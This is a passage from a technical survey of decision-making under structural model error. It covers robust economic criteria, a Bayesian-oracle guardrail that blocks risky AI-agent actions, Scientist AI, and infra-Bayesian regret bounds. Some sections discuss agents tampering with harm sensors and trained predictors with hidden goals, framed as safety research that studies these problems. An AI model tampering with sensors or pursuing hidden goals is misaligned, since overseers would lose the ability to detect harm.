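For the unprotected tank with λ at 1,000, the expected loss is at most 82.4 plus 1,000 for each nat between the truth and the nearest model. If the true overflow probability is 20 per cent, that distance is 0.14 nats and the bound is 222, against a true expected loss of 200. The guarantee weakens gradually as the models get worse, which is an advantage over a ball, whose guarantee ends at its boundary. However, λ still determines which action looks best. If every model rules out a harm that can in fact occur, the distance is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

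Obłój and Wiesel avoid choosing a radius by calculating how quickly an investor's results change as the radius grows from zero. This rate shows which decisions are fragile, but it describes only small errors because it is a slope at a single point.

The 2021 version by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues shows that, with the cost function held fixed, adding a structured model to Q can make the decision maker more pessimistic but never less. Yet a team that has just added a missing mechanism to its models would seem to have less reason for pessimism. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues accept this and suggest raising λ as Q improves, but they give no rule for how much.

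### Saying which errors to expect

The adversary looks for the most damage per nat of relative entropy and uses no knowledge of how models in the field usually fail. Andrews and colleagues address this with a "constrained multiplier" criterion, which keeps the relative-entropy penalty but lets the researcher declare some features of the model trustworthy. For example, an economist might trust the model's averages but not the rest of the distribution, and the adversary must then leave those averages unchanged.

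Results from Andrews and colleagues suggest that distrusting a model without restricting how it might be wrong changes little in estimation. When samples are large and the researcher wants a small squared error, the best estimator under unrestricted distrust is maximum likelihood, just as it would be if the researcher trusted the model completely. Maximum likelihood remains best when the researcher constrains only the averages of the chosen quantities, and the best estimator changes only when the researcher also constrains features such as their variances. For researchers unsure how much misspecification to fear, Andrews and colleagues also study simple rules that adapt to its degree, and find that in a one-parameter problem these do nearly as well as far more flexible rules.

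Other recent work relaxes the worst case over Q. That worst case comes from an axiom of caution, by which the decision maker takes a sure result unless the gamble is better under every structured model, even after allowing for that model's errors. Without this axiom, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can average over the structured models instead. If the two extreme tank models get equal weight and λ is 1,000, the unprotected tank has a value of 49.7, between the values of 17.0 and 82.4 under each model separately. The weights cannot be probabilities that each model is true, since all may be false, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret them as probabilities that each model is the best available approximation. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) also has separate terms for the perception of ambiguity, the attitude to it and the fear of misspecification.

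Formenti extends the criterion to games in which players see only part of what their opponents do. Players can then settle into behaviour based on wrong beliefs, because nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. More informative feedback reduces the number of such outcomes, but making players more averse to uncertainty has no consistent effect.

All these versions assume that the decision maker can still define the loss when the models are wrong. Andrews and colleagues give an example where this is difficult. A researcher wants to estimate the average outcome without treatment, using a model that assumes each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. If treated people also affect their neighbours, this could mean the average when nobody is treated or the average for an untreated person among treated people. The researcher cannot determine which of the two to estimate by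 adding more distributions over the data.

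## A Bayesian bound on harm when the true theory is missing

The economists' rules start from a short list of models and guard against errors that the list doesn't cover. The opposite approach is to make the list so long that it probably includes the true theory, and weight each theory by how well it fits the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. They intend it as a step towards guaranteed-safe AI. Nobody knows the true risk, so they derive an upper bound on it that a computer could in principle calculate from data.

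### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each have their own theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of the ten members put the probability that an action will cause harm at 1 per cent, and the tenth puts it at 60 per cent. The average is 6.9 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate is a valid upper bound on the probability of harm no matter which member is right.

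Real theories do not fit the data equally well, and a guardrail that always took the highest estimate would block any action that some absurd theory predicts to be harmful. Bayes' rule gives each theory τ a posterior weight in light of the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here P(τ) is the theory's prior weight, which it has before any data arrive, and P(D | τ) is the probability it gives to the data. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest value of

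posterior weight × predicted probability of harm

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and predict harm with probability 1, 30 and 90 per cent. The products are 0.009, 0.027 and 0.009, so the bound is 30 per cent. The weighted average would be 4.5 per cent.

### The guarantee for independent data

The first guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the true theory has positive prior weight. There may be infinitely many theories, as long as they can be numbered, but no two may predict the same distribution of observations. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there is a time after which the bound is never below the true probability of harm, though the theorem does not specify that time.

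The proof first shows that the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any other. On average, each observation raises the log posterior odds of the truth against a rival by the relative entropy between them. This is positive because the two make different predictions, so the odds in favour of the truth grow without limit. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 covers all the rivals at once.

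For the second step, suppose the rule selects a theory other than the true one. That theory's product of weight and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's. Its weight is smaller, so its predicted harm must be at least as high.

Both steps need the prior weight to be positive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the probability of the data, so a theory that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight however well it predicts. The comparison in the second step then gives no information about the true risk.

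### The guarantee for dependent data

A learning agent chooses its actions in light of earlier results, so its observations are not independent, and the truth may never dominate. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker property for this case. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the truth. When the true theory generates the data, the expected next value of W is never above its current value, as with a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

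posterior weight of the truth ≥ δ × prior weight of the truth

at all times.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it, and its bound is the highest probability of harm among them. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a weight of at least α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the bound therefore holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

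In this version, the size of the true theory's prior weight also matters. If that weight is one in a thousand and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00005. If the weight is zero, no positive α is small enough.

This version also allows theories that agree on all the data so far. For example, one theory might describe when harm occurs and another when the sensors record harm. Observations can't distinguish the two while the sensors work, but with a small enough α the guardrail probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

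### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The bandit had ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to an option's average reward, and each reward also included random noise. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward to expect from the best option, so the most rewarding options were also dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

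A guardrail that used the true hidden list almost eliminated deaths when it rejected all but the safest actions. When it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, deaths were common, since 25 actions at that limit give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. The behaviour of the guardrail for dependent data varied greatly with α. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so agents rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. At middle values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as cautious as the one for dependent data with a low α.

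The more elaborate bound offered no clear advantage over averaging except at settings that made the agent nearly useless. The experiment was also a favourable case, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, each with equal prior weight. It therefore did not test what happens when the true list is missing.

### Removing the true theory

Suppose a machine gives a signal in 60 per cent of hours, and a proposed action has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm. The guardrail has only two theories, with equal prior weight, and the data consist only of signals.

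| | Probability of a signal | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 60% | 30% |
| Theory A | 50% | 1% |
| Theory B | 90% | 50% |

On average, each observation changes the log of the odds for A over B by

0.6 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.29 nats

B predicts 50 times as much harm as A, so the rule selects B until A has 50 times B's weight, which typically takes about 14 observations. The bound then drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and eventually settles there, although the true risk is 30 per cent. After 100 observations, A typically has about four trillion times the weight of B.

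This guardrail's bound was valid before the first observation but failed as data accumulated, because B, the only theory that was cautious enough, predicts signals badly and was dropped. The version for dependent data only delays this failure. B typically drops out after about 24 observations when α is one in a thousand, and after about 47 when α is one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from it. In predicting signals, A is 0.02 nats from the truth and B is 0.31, so A gains 0.29 nats on B per observation. If two theories are equally close, the posterior may never settle. In their example, a coin is fair and the only two theories with prior weight err equally in opposite directions, such as by predicting 60 and 40 per cent heads. The log of the odds then follows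 a random walk, and each theory has nearly all the weight infinitely often. If one theory predicted a 1 per cent chance of harm and the other 50 per cent, the bound would swing between those values indefinitely.

A theory can predict signals accurately and still be wrong about harm. One that puts the signal at exactly 60 per cent and harm at zero has a relative entropy of zero on these data. Recording harm would help. If the agent took the action every hour and the data included the results, the harm records would favour B by 0.70 nats per hour, more than the 0.29 by which the signals favour A, and the bound would settle at 50 per cent. But if each hour brought three independent signals of the same kind, they would favour A by 0.87 nats in total, and the posterior would concentrate on A again. The bound would then be 1 per cent, even though harm occurs in 30 per cent of the guardrail's own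 records.

When harm is among the recorded variables, Pinsker's inequality implies that a theory within D nats of the truth is wrong about the probability of harm by at most √(D/2). For a D of 0.02, this bound is 10 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use for rare disasters. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires a D of 0.00000002.

### Bayesian inference with a wrong model

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this concentration on the closest theories holds generally under certain conditions, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts. Later work extends the result to learners whose actions affect their data. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the posterior of such a learner concentrates on theories that are nearly the closest for the mix of actions taken so far. This is a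 problem for a guardrail, because when it blocks an action it also loses the data that might show its theory of that action to be wrong.

When Berk's conditions fail, the posterior can do worse than the best theory on the list. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen give an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017). They fitted ordinary linear regressions that assumed all data points were equally noisy, when some were noisier than others. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured models with more and more variables.

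Their remedy is to temper the posterior by raising the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered weight ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η

An η below 1 makes each observation count for less. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data, and it did well on these regressions. It would not fix the guardrail with theories A and B, because tempering can help the posterior find the closest theory, and here that is A, the dangerous one. With η at one half, A would still dominate the posterior, after about 27 observations instead of 14.

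Adding theories helps only if they are the right ones. Adding a theory with a 60 per cent signal rate and a 30 per cent harm rate puts the true theory in the set, but adding one with a 60 per cent signal rate and a 1 per cent harm rate leaves the bound just as wrong, even though it fits the signals better than A. A designer who does not know the true risk could pair every signal rate with several harm rates, say 1, 30 and 60 per cent. Signals cannot distinguish theories that differ only in their harm rates, so with a small enough α the guardrail keeps the theory with 60 per cent harm. The bound is then valid, but no number of signals will lower it.

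The true theory does not have to be on the list, as long as the guardrail keeps some theory that is pessimistic enough. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that learn while staying within a safe region. Such an agent stays safe even with a wrong model if, for every state and action in the region, the model's worst prediction is at least as bad as what would really happen. B met this kind of condition until the data eliminated B. The condition is hard to check, because a designer who could check it would already have a bound on the true risk.

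### A class that contains every program

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. Its main project is Scientist AI, which he and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In this plan, a world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and a second component combines them to estimate the probability of any statement. The system has no goals of its own, and one proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents that do.

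In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explicitly require realizability, meaning that at least one causal model in the class must give exactly the true distribution. They defend this requirement by arguing that the class is extremely broad, since it includes models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure, and conclude that the class can express every known scientific model. Every model has positive prior weight, which falls exponentially with the model's length.

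This handles many structural errors well. A short program can describe rain on the water tank, a valve that sticks or a rattle that influences the operators. Since the outcomes are sentences, the outcome space includes contamination too.

This breadth makes the bound for dependent data overly cautious. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. If a copy of that program adds a 50-bit clause under which the proposed action causes a disaster, the copy has about 10⁻¹⁵ times the weight of the original. No past observation contradicts the copy, so the guardrail keeps it and the bound is close to 100 per cent. Such a copy exists for almost any action not yet tried. An α small enough for the guarantee therefore blocks nearly everything, and the guarantee is lost if α is larger. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed excessive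 caution as an open problem, and suggested that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour.

The 2026 paper also requires every future event to share its mechanism with some past event, so that past data constrain predictions. This requirement would exclude some of the invented disasters, but also any real mechanism that has never operated before, so it is itself a structural assumption.

### The objection from computation

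No computer can weigh every possible program, so practical methods work with a sample, and a theory outside the sample gets no weight, whatever its prior probability. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), for instance, represents the posterior by a finite set of hypotheses that a language model wrote in ordinary language. The prior probability of such a hypothesis is intractable to calculate, so the method only samples from the prior. Finding a theory with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by sampling alone would take about 10³⁰ attempts. A search guided by the data could be far quicker, but the guarantee would then depend on the search as well as on the breadth of the class.

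Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the posterior and another component to propose relevant hypotheses for each question. In reply to the objection, Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computation. Until then, the system should leave safety margins and decline to answer when it is very uncertain.

That is sensible protection against approximation error, but does not help with a missing theory. With only A and B on the list, 1 per cent is almost exactly the correct posterior answer, and the posterior leaves almost no uncertainty about it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. They could trust it to report its posterior honestly, but the posterior may put high probability on a wrong answer.

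### A guarantee relative to the posterior

The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by their score on the training objective and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to underestimate the risk at every one of those turns. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

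The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the true probability. If the true risk is 30 per cent but the posterior's estimate is 1 per cent, a predictor that also outputs 1 per cent may count as safe. A missing mechanism could also produce all 10,000 underestimates at once, without any hidden goal. The argument that coordinated errors are rare does not cover this case, because it concerns departures from the posterior, and here the posterior itself is wrong.

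The paper acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. The 2024 bound applied to the true risk, but only if the true theory was among those considered. The 2026 theorem can be proved without that condition, but it does not bound the true risk. The 2026 guardrail also goes back to averaging over theories, so a theory that is alone in predicting harm has little influence.

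The 2024 paper suggests relaxing the requirement by deriving bounds from theories that explain only part of the world, so no single theory has to be right about everything.

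## Learning with credal sets as partial descriptions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning from partial descriptions of the world. Such a description can be true even when nobody can write down a true theory of the whole. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and it counts as true if the set contains the real distribution. A newer branch, robust online decision making, adds bounds on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. This work provides the strongest argument that credal models can represent structural error, because a hypothesis can be true without including the mechanisms behind the outcomes.

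Take a machine that prints an endless row of bits. A fair coin decides every even-numbered bit, and nobody knows what decides the odd-numbered ones. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions over rows in which

P(bit is 1 | all earlier bits) = 1/2 at every even position

Any mixture of two such distributions also meets the condition, so the set is convex. An agent that values bets by their worst-case expectation would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the tenth bit is 1, and nothing for the same bet on the eleventh. The odd bits might copy earlier ones, follow the digits of pi, or come from someone who wants the agent to lose. The set contains all these possibilities, so none of them makes the hypothesis false.

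A Bayesian who spreads a prior over the members of the set ends up with their average, a single distribution that gives every odd bit a definite probability. If that probability is 50 per cent for the eleventh bit, the Bayesian will pay 49 cents for the bet on it, even to a seller who controls the bit.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy attributed the problem to limited computation. An agent can calculate only with fairly simple distributions, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is equally simple. A credal set can have a simple description even if some of its members are too complex for any computer. This matters most when the environment contains the learner itself or other agents as capable as the learner, because no agent can hold a complete model of such an environment.

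The hypothesis about the bits allows the odd bits to follow any pattern that doesn't help predict the even ones. For example, it rules out a hidden mechanism that tosses the coin early and prints the result at both position 9 and position 10. The even bits would still be fair when taken alone, but bit 9 would reveal bit 10.

### Updating a set of distributions

An infra-Bayesian agent starts with several credal sets K₁, K₂ and so on, and gives each a prior weight w. The value of a policy is

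Σ wᵢ × (worst-case expected reward over Kᵢ)

The agent therefore averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, and assumes the worst within each one.

Learning from an observation is harder than in the Bayesian case. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but this can make an agent abandon its own best plan. Suppose a marble is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. The agent wins a prize if the marble is yellow. If not, the agent is told that it isn't yellow and then bets on red or blue. Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on blue, because "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the split, while "red or yellow" might win with probability only 1/3. But once the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and that of blue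 between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red.

The switch is a mistake by the agent's own standard. When there are few blue marbles, there are many yellow ones, so the agent would probably have won already, but the updated probabilities no longer reflect this. Kosoy and Appel fix this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, the prior probability of the branch the agent has reached and the reward it expected from the other branches. With these numbers, the agent still chooses blue. The later work on decision making uses plain credal sets and evaluates a learner by its total reward from the start.

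### Models, consistency and regret

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that repeatedly takes an action a and receives an observation o. The agent knows the reward function r(a, o), whose values lie between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. Let θ(h, a) be the real distribution of the observation when the agent takes action a after history h. The environment is consistent with M if

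θ(h, a) is in M(a) for every history h and every action a

The reward per round that M guarantees is

V(M) = max over a of [ min over p in M(a) of E_p[ r(a, o) ] ]

An agent that knew M could secure this much by always taking the best action. Regret measures how far a learner falls short of it over T rounds:

regret = T × V(M) − expected total reward

Appel and Kosoy measure a learner's regret on a model M by its largest regret over all environments consistent with M. They look for learners for which this worst-case regret is small on every model in a class, so that the learner does well whichever of those models is true. The setting includes robust Markov decision processes whose uncertainty sets the agent has to learn.

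Several models can be true at once, since a weak description and a strong one may both fit. A learner with low regret against the whole class then earns at least about as much as the best of the true models guarantees. Appel and Kosoy reject the stricter standard of comparing the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, because in some robust decision processes regret under that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

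### Room for a missing mechanism

Consistency restricts the distribution after each history, whatever produces that distribution. It may differ from one round to the next, depend on everything the agent has done, or come from a hidden variable. In the plant with the rattle, the chance of harm from action 1 is 16 per cent in the first hour, but because of a permanent hidden defect it rises above 24 per cent after a single harmful hour. A model that limits the chance to 24 per cent is therefore false, since the limit has to hold after every history. A model with a limit of 30 per cent is true of the plant, and would also be true if the defect came and went or responded to the operators.

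Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an example in which an agent learns part of a system and the rest is left unspecified. A city sets the traffic lights at two crossings. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach, through the first crossing, or to the cinema, through the second. Another road crosses both routes. The model assumes that the expected numbers of trips from the neighbourhood and on the other road are fixed, and the city has to learn them. The model does not specify how residents divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

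Suppose the numbers are 1,000 and 500 trips a day, each crossing has a 60-second cycle, and no light may last less than 10 seconds. If each direction gets 30 seconds, drivers wait a total of 15,000 seconds however the residents divide. Lights tuned for the beach would cut this to about 10,400 seconds if everyone went to the beach, but raise it to about 27,900 if everyone went to the cinema. The equal setting has the shortest worst-case wait, and the city can find it without a theory of why people go to the beach. The model fixes the total number of trips, so it would not cover a new stadium that attracted extra trips.

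Kosoy also gives a medical example, in which a patient has three symptoms. The model specifies how treatment affects two of them but leaves the third open because doctors understand it poorly. Ordinary bandit methods cannot handle either case, because some require each action to have a fixed distribution of results, and others require that there be few actions or that rewards vary with the action in a regular way.

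### How fast the regret grows

Both examples belong to a class that Kosoy calls linear. In this class, each action fixes certain weighted averages of the outcomes, in a way that depends on a limited number of unknown quantities, and leaves everything else open. Kosoy proves that regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, and the bound on regret per round is about a tenth as large.

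The bound also includes a multiplier that grows with the square of the number of dimensions of the unknown quantities. The multiplier is larger when a constraint meets the edge of the set of possible outcomes at a shallow angle, because a small error in the constraint can then change the worst outcome a lot. Kosoy proves that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on this angle.

The class allows only equations, such as a fixed total number of trips. That is a serious restriction for safety, where people usually want inequalities, such as a success rate of at least 60 per cent. Kosoy shows that for one family of inequalities, with actions in D dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as

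N^((D−3)/(D−1))

over N rounds. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so a hundred times as many rounds bring about 63 times the regret, and the average loss per round hardly falls. Inequalities cause less trouble when the agent has only a few separate actions, because it can try each of them many times.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear models. They define a quantity that measures how much regret a learner may have to incur from models it cannot yet tell apart. If this quantity shrinks quickly enough as the learner's estimates improve, and good enough estimates are possible, average regret per round falls towards zero at a definite rate. If the quantity shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

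Their general method improves two earlier results. For robust linear bandits, the multiplier grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. For robust Markov decision processes with a limited number of states and actions, regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, where the best earlier bound grew as the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, those rates give 1,000 and 10,000 before any multipliers. (The new bound also assumes a limit on the total reward that nature can allow within an episode.)

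Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market to compare models. Bayes' rule would multiply each model's prior weight by the probability the model gave to the observation, but a model that requires only an average reward of at least 0.7 gives no exact probability to any observation. In the market, each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions lie outside the model's credal sets. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. Since no bettor can keep profiting forever, the predictions have to approach the credal sets of any true model.

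That alone would not prevent overoptimism. Suppose the true model requires an average reward of at least 0.7, the real average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is inside the set, so the true model's bettor makes no profit, but the learner still overrates the action. Appel and Kosoy therefore add another bettor, who profits whenever rewards fall short of the predictions.

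### The cost of computing a choice

These 2024 and 2025 results limit how many rounds a learner needs, but not how long it takes to compute each action. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the first efficient method for a linear case, in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and the reward is linear in both. Their learner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Its regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, which they show is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, worked from their notes to improve the regret rate from the 2/3 power of the number of rounds to the square root.

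The method stores what the learner has seen as an ellipsoid that covers combinations of actions and average outcomes. To rate an action, it finds the outcome that minimizes the reward plus a penalty for being far from the ellipsoid. This resembles the penalty that the economists' adversary incurs for leaving the list of models. The learner repeats the best-rated action until the average outcome is far enough from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The learner may never discover everything nature could do, but it needs to learn only about the outcomes that nature produces.

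Small changes to the problem remove this efficiency. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the actions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The simplex case matters most because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The distributions over "safe", "damaged" and "destroyed", for example, form a triangle. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true model cannot choose the best action efficiently, unless all NP problems have efficient solutions. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which choosing is easy once the model is known, but learning is still hard.

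NP-hardness concerns a problem's hardest cases, so approximate methods may work well on many cases that arise in practice. If the agent has only a moderate number of separate actions, the learner can ignore the credal sets and use a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards, which also has square-root regret. A world model detailed enough to certify a powerful AI system is unlikely to be that simple. ARIA, which plans to use imprecise probability in its own world models, helped fund both papers.

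### Predictions that list several outcomes

Set-valued hypotheses are also useful without probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a car whose motion depends on physics and on the driver. A hypothesis lists the positions the car could reach in the next instant, given its engine and brakes, without modeling the driver. The learner also answers with a list, which is correct if it includes the position the car reaches and no position that the true hypothesis excludes.

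Kosoy proves that for every class of such hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. In the last case, the learner may never improve.

Leaving outcomes open makes learning slower. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, one of which is true, a good learner makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake can rule out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Kosoy constructs 1,000 set-valued hypotheses that can force 999 mistakes. Each allows either of two labels everywhere except at one point, where it allows only one, so a single observation rules out very few hypotheses. All these bounds assume that the true hypothesis is in the class, and Kosoy does not address the case where it is not.

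### When every description is false

Filan questioned this assumption in the interview. He pointed out that a Bayesian could also average over a convex set, and would do well inside the set and badly outside it. He asked how the set then helps with a world that no hypothesis describes. Kosoy replied that each set stands for a property the world might have, and that the agent considers many such sets. If the world is inside one of them, "you will learn this fact and exploit it". This explains why the agent does not need a complete model, but it does not cover a world outside every set. Kosoy and Pathak explicitly require the class to contain a true hypothesis, though each hypothesis describes the environment only partly.

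This is still a realizability assumption, though a much weaker one. Suppose a main pump and a standby pump can each supply a factory, and the standby works in exactly half of all rounds. Under the only model in the class, the main pump works with probability at least 60 per cent after every history, so the agent always runs the main pump. If hidden corrosion lowers the main pump's success rate to 40 per cent, the agent can expect 4,000 successes in 10,000 rounds, compared with the 6,000 guaranteed under the model and the 5,000 the standby would have given.

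Now add a weaker model, in which the main pump works at least 40 per cent of the time and the standby half the time, and a third that leaves both pumps open. For a learner with a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the guarantees are:

| Real situation | Strongest true model | Guaranteed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump works at least 60% of the time | first | 5,900 |
| Corrosion lowers the main pump to 40% | second | 4,900 |
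| A power failure stops both pumps | third | 0 |

The second row shows that an agent with partial descriptions can recover from a cause that no model includes. Its guarantee there comes entirely from the standby, so it would be the same if the second model placed no constraint on the main pump. Neither useful model holds during the power failure, because it affects both pumps together. The third model is true in every situation, so it satisfies the condition, but it guarantees nothing, like the set of all distributions over the tank's water level.

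A learner can sometimes detect that every model in its class is wrong. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm drops a model once the gap between the market's predictions and that model's sets grows too large, which rarely happens to a true model. If no model remains, an engineer has good reason to distrust them all. But this warning comes only after nature has broken the constraints, and the theorems do not specify what the agent should do next.

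### Building the set from observed distributions

In infra-Bayesianism, someone has to propose the constraints. Credal learning theory, which Michele Caprio and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead builds the credal set from differences between several training sets. For example, the training sets might come from five hospitals, each with its own distribution of patients. In a simple version, the credal set consists of the five distributions and all their mixtures. The theory then bounds a classifier's error at a new hospital, provided that the hospital's distribution is also in the set.

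A set of this kind is easier to defend than one a designer invents, because it reflects differences that have occurred, but it is also narrower. If the share of patients with a disease ranges from 4 to 9 per cent across the five hospitals, no mixture describes a hospital where it is 12 per cent. If all five use the same type of scanner, no mixture describes how the classifier performs with another type. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could leave the scanner's effect open even without data from other types, but it would then need some other constraint to guarantee anything useful.

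### What low regret permits

Even if the model class contains a true model, a regret bound covers only the rewards and observations that the designer specified in advance. An agent rewarded only for the tank's water level can have zero regret while farm chemicals poison the town.

Regret is also a total, so it does not limit the loss in any one round. Over 10,000 rounds with a maximum reward of 1, a regret of 100 allows a loss of 1 per cent of the maximum total. The agent might lose 0.01 in every round, or earn nothing in 100 of them. Penalising disasters more heavily does not by itself prevent such concentrated losses. Suppose the reward is 1 for an ordinary round and −999 for a disaster. To apply the theory, the designer has to rescale rewards to between 0 and 1. A regret of 100 on that scale is 100,000 on the original one, which still allows 100 disasters.

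The learning algorithms also take risks on purpose. They assume the worst within each model, but among the models that still fit the data, they act on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. The agent does well if that model is true and usually learns something if it is false. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues instead favours plausible theories that predict more harm. Suppose one untested model puts a new valve's risk of explosion at zero and another allows any risk. A learner of Kosoy's kind may well open the valve to test the first model.

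An irreversible disaster undermines the guarantee more seriously. Suppose a wrong action can destroy the plant, after which every action earns zero. Consistency applies after every history, including those in which the plant has been destroyed. A true model must therefore allow an expected reward of zero for every action. Its guaranteed value V(M) is zero, so even an agent that destroys the plant in the first round has no regret. Appel and Kosoy's version for decision processes can represent destruction within an episode, but every new episode begins with the plant intact.

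## Guaranteed-safe AI and the ARIA programme

A learner can destroy the system it controls before it identifies which of its models is true. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim to prevent this by having a verifier check each action or policy before the AI carries it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, allowing for more than can really happen. It should handle Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, which they call Bayesian. It need not describe everything, so a model for the tank's controller can leave out the tank's colour.

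The formal version starts with a fixed set of world states, a fixed set of observations and a fixed set of actions. A world model is then a function

m(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation

The set can be a credal set or contain a single distribution. This setup resembles a robust Markov decision process, with observations added because the AI system may not see the whole state. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the worst-case probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

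Such a model can allow for many structural errors. If its sets are wide enough, it covers the plant's permanent defect or the pipe that runs past the houses without naming either. But its states and observations are fixed from the start. The verbal definition requires the model to cover every relevant effect, but the formula doesn't enforce this. If a model of the tank includes only its level, a verifier given that model cannot detect that farm chemicals matter.

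### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if built successfully. The last column below applies the ranking to structural error.

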